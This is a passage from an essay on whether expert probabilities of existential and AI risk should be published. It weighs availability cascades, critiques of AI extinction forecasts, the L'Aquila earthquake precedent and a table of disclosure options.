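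This advice is hard to follow if the estimates are published online, since journalists can read anything that researchers can. An organiser has more control over how easy a number is to misuse than over who reads it. "Between one in a thousand and one in five, depending on the expert" is harder for a headline writer to distort than "5%".

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how public fears can grow without new evidence. People judge an event as more likely when they can easily think of examples, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. When some people express alarm, others hear about the danger more often, find it easier to imagine and become alarmed themselves. Some people adopt the fear because they think the others know something, and some only pretend to share it because they want approval. Campaigners can deliberately start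 this process to serve their cause.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is the US scare about Alar, a chemical that apple growers used. An environmental group's report, which they considered vastly exaggerated, spread so much fear that growers stopped using Alar. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns can also do good by drawing attention to serious, neglected problems.

They proposed publishing the estimates on a website that would list the probability of each risk, or a range of probabilities, in terms a high-school student could understand, with more technical detail underneath. Where scientists disagreed, the site would present the opposing arguments. They preferred that an independent organisation run it, because people might not trust a government site to stay out of party politics.

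The proposal is less convincing for existential risk than for chemicals on apples. Kuran and Sunstein imagined scientists quickly testing each alarming claim and posting the result, but nobody can test a claim about human extinction that way. The site would have to list opinions instead, and those might be products of a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein recognised part of this problem, noting that scientists may be reluctant to challenge accepted views in public and that experts with models can be more overconfident than laypeople when events are hard to predict.

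Another of their suggestions, which would suit catastrophic risk well, is for the site to post anonymous surveys next to surveys that people answered under their own names. If an organiser assigned experts to the two versions at random, a large difference in their estimates would suggest that concern for reputation affected the named answers. For example, if the named experts gave a median of 5% and the anonymous ones gave 1%, the named estimate would overstate what experts privately believe. This test would not require knowing the true risk, but it would miss experts who had sincerely adopted their colleagues' views.

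### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a government must be able to justify its actions, especially when they are costly and burden some people more than others. If it restricted the release of AI models because a forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10%, the people who lost out would be entitled to ask how the forecaster arrived at that figure.

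They consider three possible bases for a forecast. The first is counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and physicists can estimate how much energy would cause a global disaster. There is no comparable theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, and the judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least 12% for extinction by 2100 and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

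Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers as forecasters intend. They think experts are expressing vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't call anyone a techno-optimist unless their figure was about a thousand times lower.

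Molly Hickman, the Metaculus product manager who replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, took the opposite view of vagueness, arguing that giving up numbers would make misunderstandings worse because people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. She imagined a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off American electricity for a day would raise the sceptic's estimate to one in a thousand, but the worried person's only to 10.2%, because the worried person already thinks such an attack is 80% likely, while the sceptic gives it 1%.

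The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman probably didn't intend the inconsistency, but it supports her case. Nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that a cyberattack would be worrying.

Hickman also described how Metaculus forecasters tracked the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Their combined estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Meanwhile, news articles were predicting that Russia would not invade. This shows how useful a public probability can be, though a Metaculus employee chose the example and readers could soon see whether the invasion happened.

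Other readers questioned the policy conclusion of Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend measures that help even if the risk from AI is negligible and oppose restrictions on its development. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also want policies that work well if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, but who has to produce evidence doesn't affect how large the risk is.

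Another reader pointed out that a single probability reflects both the danger and how people are expected to respond to it. Astronomers might put the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity close to zero because they expect governments to deflect it. If a government decided not to prepare because the estimate was so low, the estimate would then be too low. Organisers can avoid this by asking for two probabilities, one assuming that a particular precaution goes ahead and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference between them is also more useful to a government deciding whether to pay for the precaution.

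Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but they want every forecast to come with an explanation of the process and evidence behind it. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing this, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only combined numbers. They also support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as the effect of AI on jobs, where a forecaster can build up a track record. They therefore oppose using unexplained probabilities to justify policy, but their argument gives little reason to keep the probabilities secret.

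### The cost of withholding

A government without a published probability must still decide whether to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the government weighs costs against expected benefits, the precaution is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. An official who rejects it because the expected benefit is too small is treating the chance as lower than 0.2%, even if nobody has written down a number.

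Stating the threshold can make disagreement among experts less of a problem. In the earlier panel of ten, the estimates ranged from 0.1% to 50%, but nine were above the 0.2% threshold. Those nine experts would therefore support the precaution, and the government would not need to know which estimate was best. The government would learn of this agreement only if the panel published its individual estimates.

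If some experts publish their estimates and others withhold them, the public may also see an unrepresentative sample. The median for the whole panel is 3.5%. If only the half with the highest estimates published them, the public would see 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 50%, with a median of 10%. If only the other half published, the median would be 1%. A norm that discourages publication could therefore bias the published median upward or downward, depending on which experts ignore it.

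People may also withhold information for reasons that seem considerate. Murayama (2025) models a network with a well-connected core and a less connected edge. Someone at the edge may keep a finding private so that people in the core don't overreact. The whole group can lose a great deal because the core never benefits from the information.

Unpublished estimates can still circulate privately. Experts in a close-knit field will hear each other's estimates at conferences and may copy them. Outsiders then can't see the copying, point out a shared mistake or add what they know.

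### Earthquake probabilities after L'Aquila

After a disaster in Italy, earthquake scientists had to decide how to publish low probabilities. In early 2009, months of small tremors alarmed residents of L'Aquila. A government advisory commission met there on 31 March, and officials reassured the public. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

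The Italian authorities also asked an international commission, led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan, how to use earthquake forecasts. In 2011 it recommended giving the public regularly updated information about short-term probabilities. Tremors can raise the chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more, but the chance usually stays below 1% a day. Suppose the daily chance rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Telling people there is no danger would be misleading, but so would telling them to expect an earthquake, since none would occur on 999 out of 1,000 such days.

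When an agency publishes estimates on a regular schedule, residents learn what a normal day looks like and can decide for themselves how to respond to an unusual one. Someone in a fragile old house might sleep elsewhere for a week, while a neighbour in a modern building stays at home. If the agency publishes only when its scientists are worried, the announcement itself is alarming, and people have no ordinary figures to compare with the new one.

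An organisation could publish estimates of existential risk on a schedule too. A standing panel that reports twice a year, whatever its members estimate, can't be accused of waiting for an alarming result. Readers can also see whether a new figure is unusual for that panel.

Earthquake forecasting is a weaker precedent in other respects. Seismologists can test their models against thousands of earthquakes, so they have good reason to trust a probability of one in 1,000. They calculate that probability from recorded tremors, whereas a panel on existential risk collects opinions. Publishing the panel's median every six months would also give its members a new number to anchor on each time.

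### Ways of publishing

Organisers can choose how much to reveal and when. The table compares the main options, which they can also combine.

| Form of disclosure | What it can prevent | What it costs | Whether anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the estimates | New readers anchoring on them, sensational headlines and some information hazards | Decisions rest on unstated numbers, and private copying continues | Economists have modelled it, with mixed results |
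| Publish after a blind round | Panellists copying one another's answers | Takes longer, and doesn't remove the influence of earlier estimates or protect later readers | Yes, for company earnings on Estimize |
| Publish the spread instead of one figure | Readers mistaking a median for a consensus | Harder to quote, and lets people choose the end they like | Partly, in laboratory exchanges of estimates |
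| Attach reasons and sources | Double counting and unexamined copying | Takes more work and may reveal hazardous details | Partly, in experiments on overlapping reports and group discussion |
| State the independent impression and the effect of deference separately | Borrowed estimates passing as new evidence | Requires people to know why they believe something | No direct test of its effect on accuracy |

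A blind round is the option with the best evidence, which comes from the Estimize experiment. It also has little downside, because the organiser can publish everything afterwards. But it protects only the people in that round from herding.

Publishing a spread of estimates, though popular, may do little to improve the next round. Seeing every estimate helped the groups studied by Jayles and colleagues about as much as seeing only the average. A spread should still help readers who want to know how far experts disagree. A short version could give the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, much as American universities report admitted students' test scores.

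Readers can better judge whether estimates are independent if they see the experts' reasons and sources than if they see only how much the estimates vary. If four experts name the same report as their main reason for giving 10%, a reader can treat them as closer to one source than to four. A persuasive but mistaken argument can spread as easily as a number, but other people can examine the argument and find the flaw, which they can't do with a number alone.

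The last form of disclosure applies most directly to Ada, Ben and Carla. If Ben and Carla reported their independent impressions of 1% alongside the 10% they took from Ada, readers would see that only she had found evidence. Some forecasters try to avoid starting cascades by publishing an estimate close to their independent impression. Reporting both numbers is safer, because readers who don't know about this adjustment could misinterpret a single estimate.

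An organiser could still misuse the separate numbers by averaging them. The mean of the three independent impressions is 4%, and their geometric mean of odds is 2.2%. Both are too low, because Ben and Carla's 1% is only their starting point. Ada's research is all the evidence the group has, and it supports 10%. Experts should also say how much work they have done on a question, so that organisers don't treat a low estimate from someone who has never studied it as evidence that the risk is low.

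Researchers could test the less studied forms on questions that resolve within months. They could show some readers one published estimate, others ten, and others the same ten with shared sources marked, then ask everyone for a forecast. If Aird is right about anchors, readers who see ten estimates should forecast more accurately than readers who see one. If shared sources are the main problem, that advantage should be small unless the sources are marked. Comparing these groups with one that saw no estimates would show whether publishing any helped.
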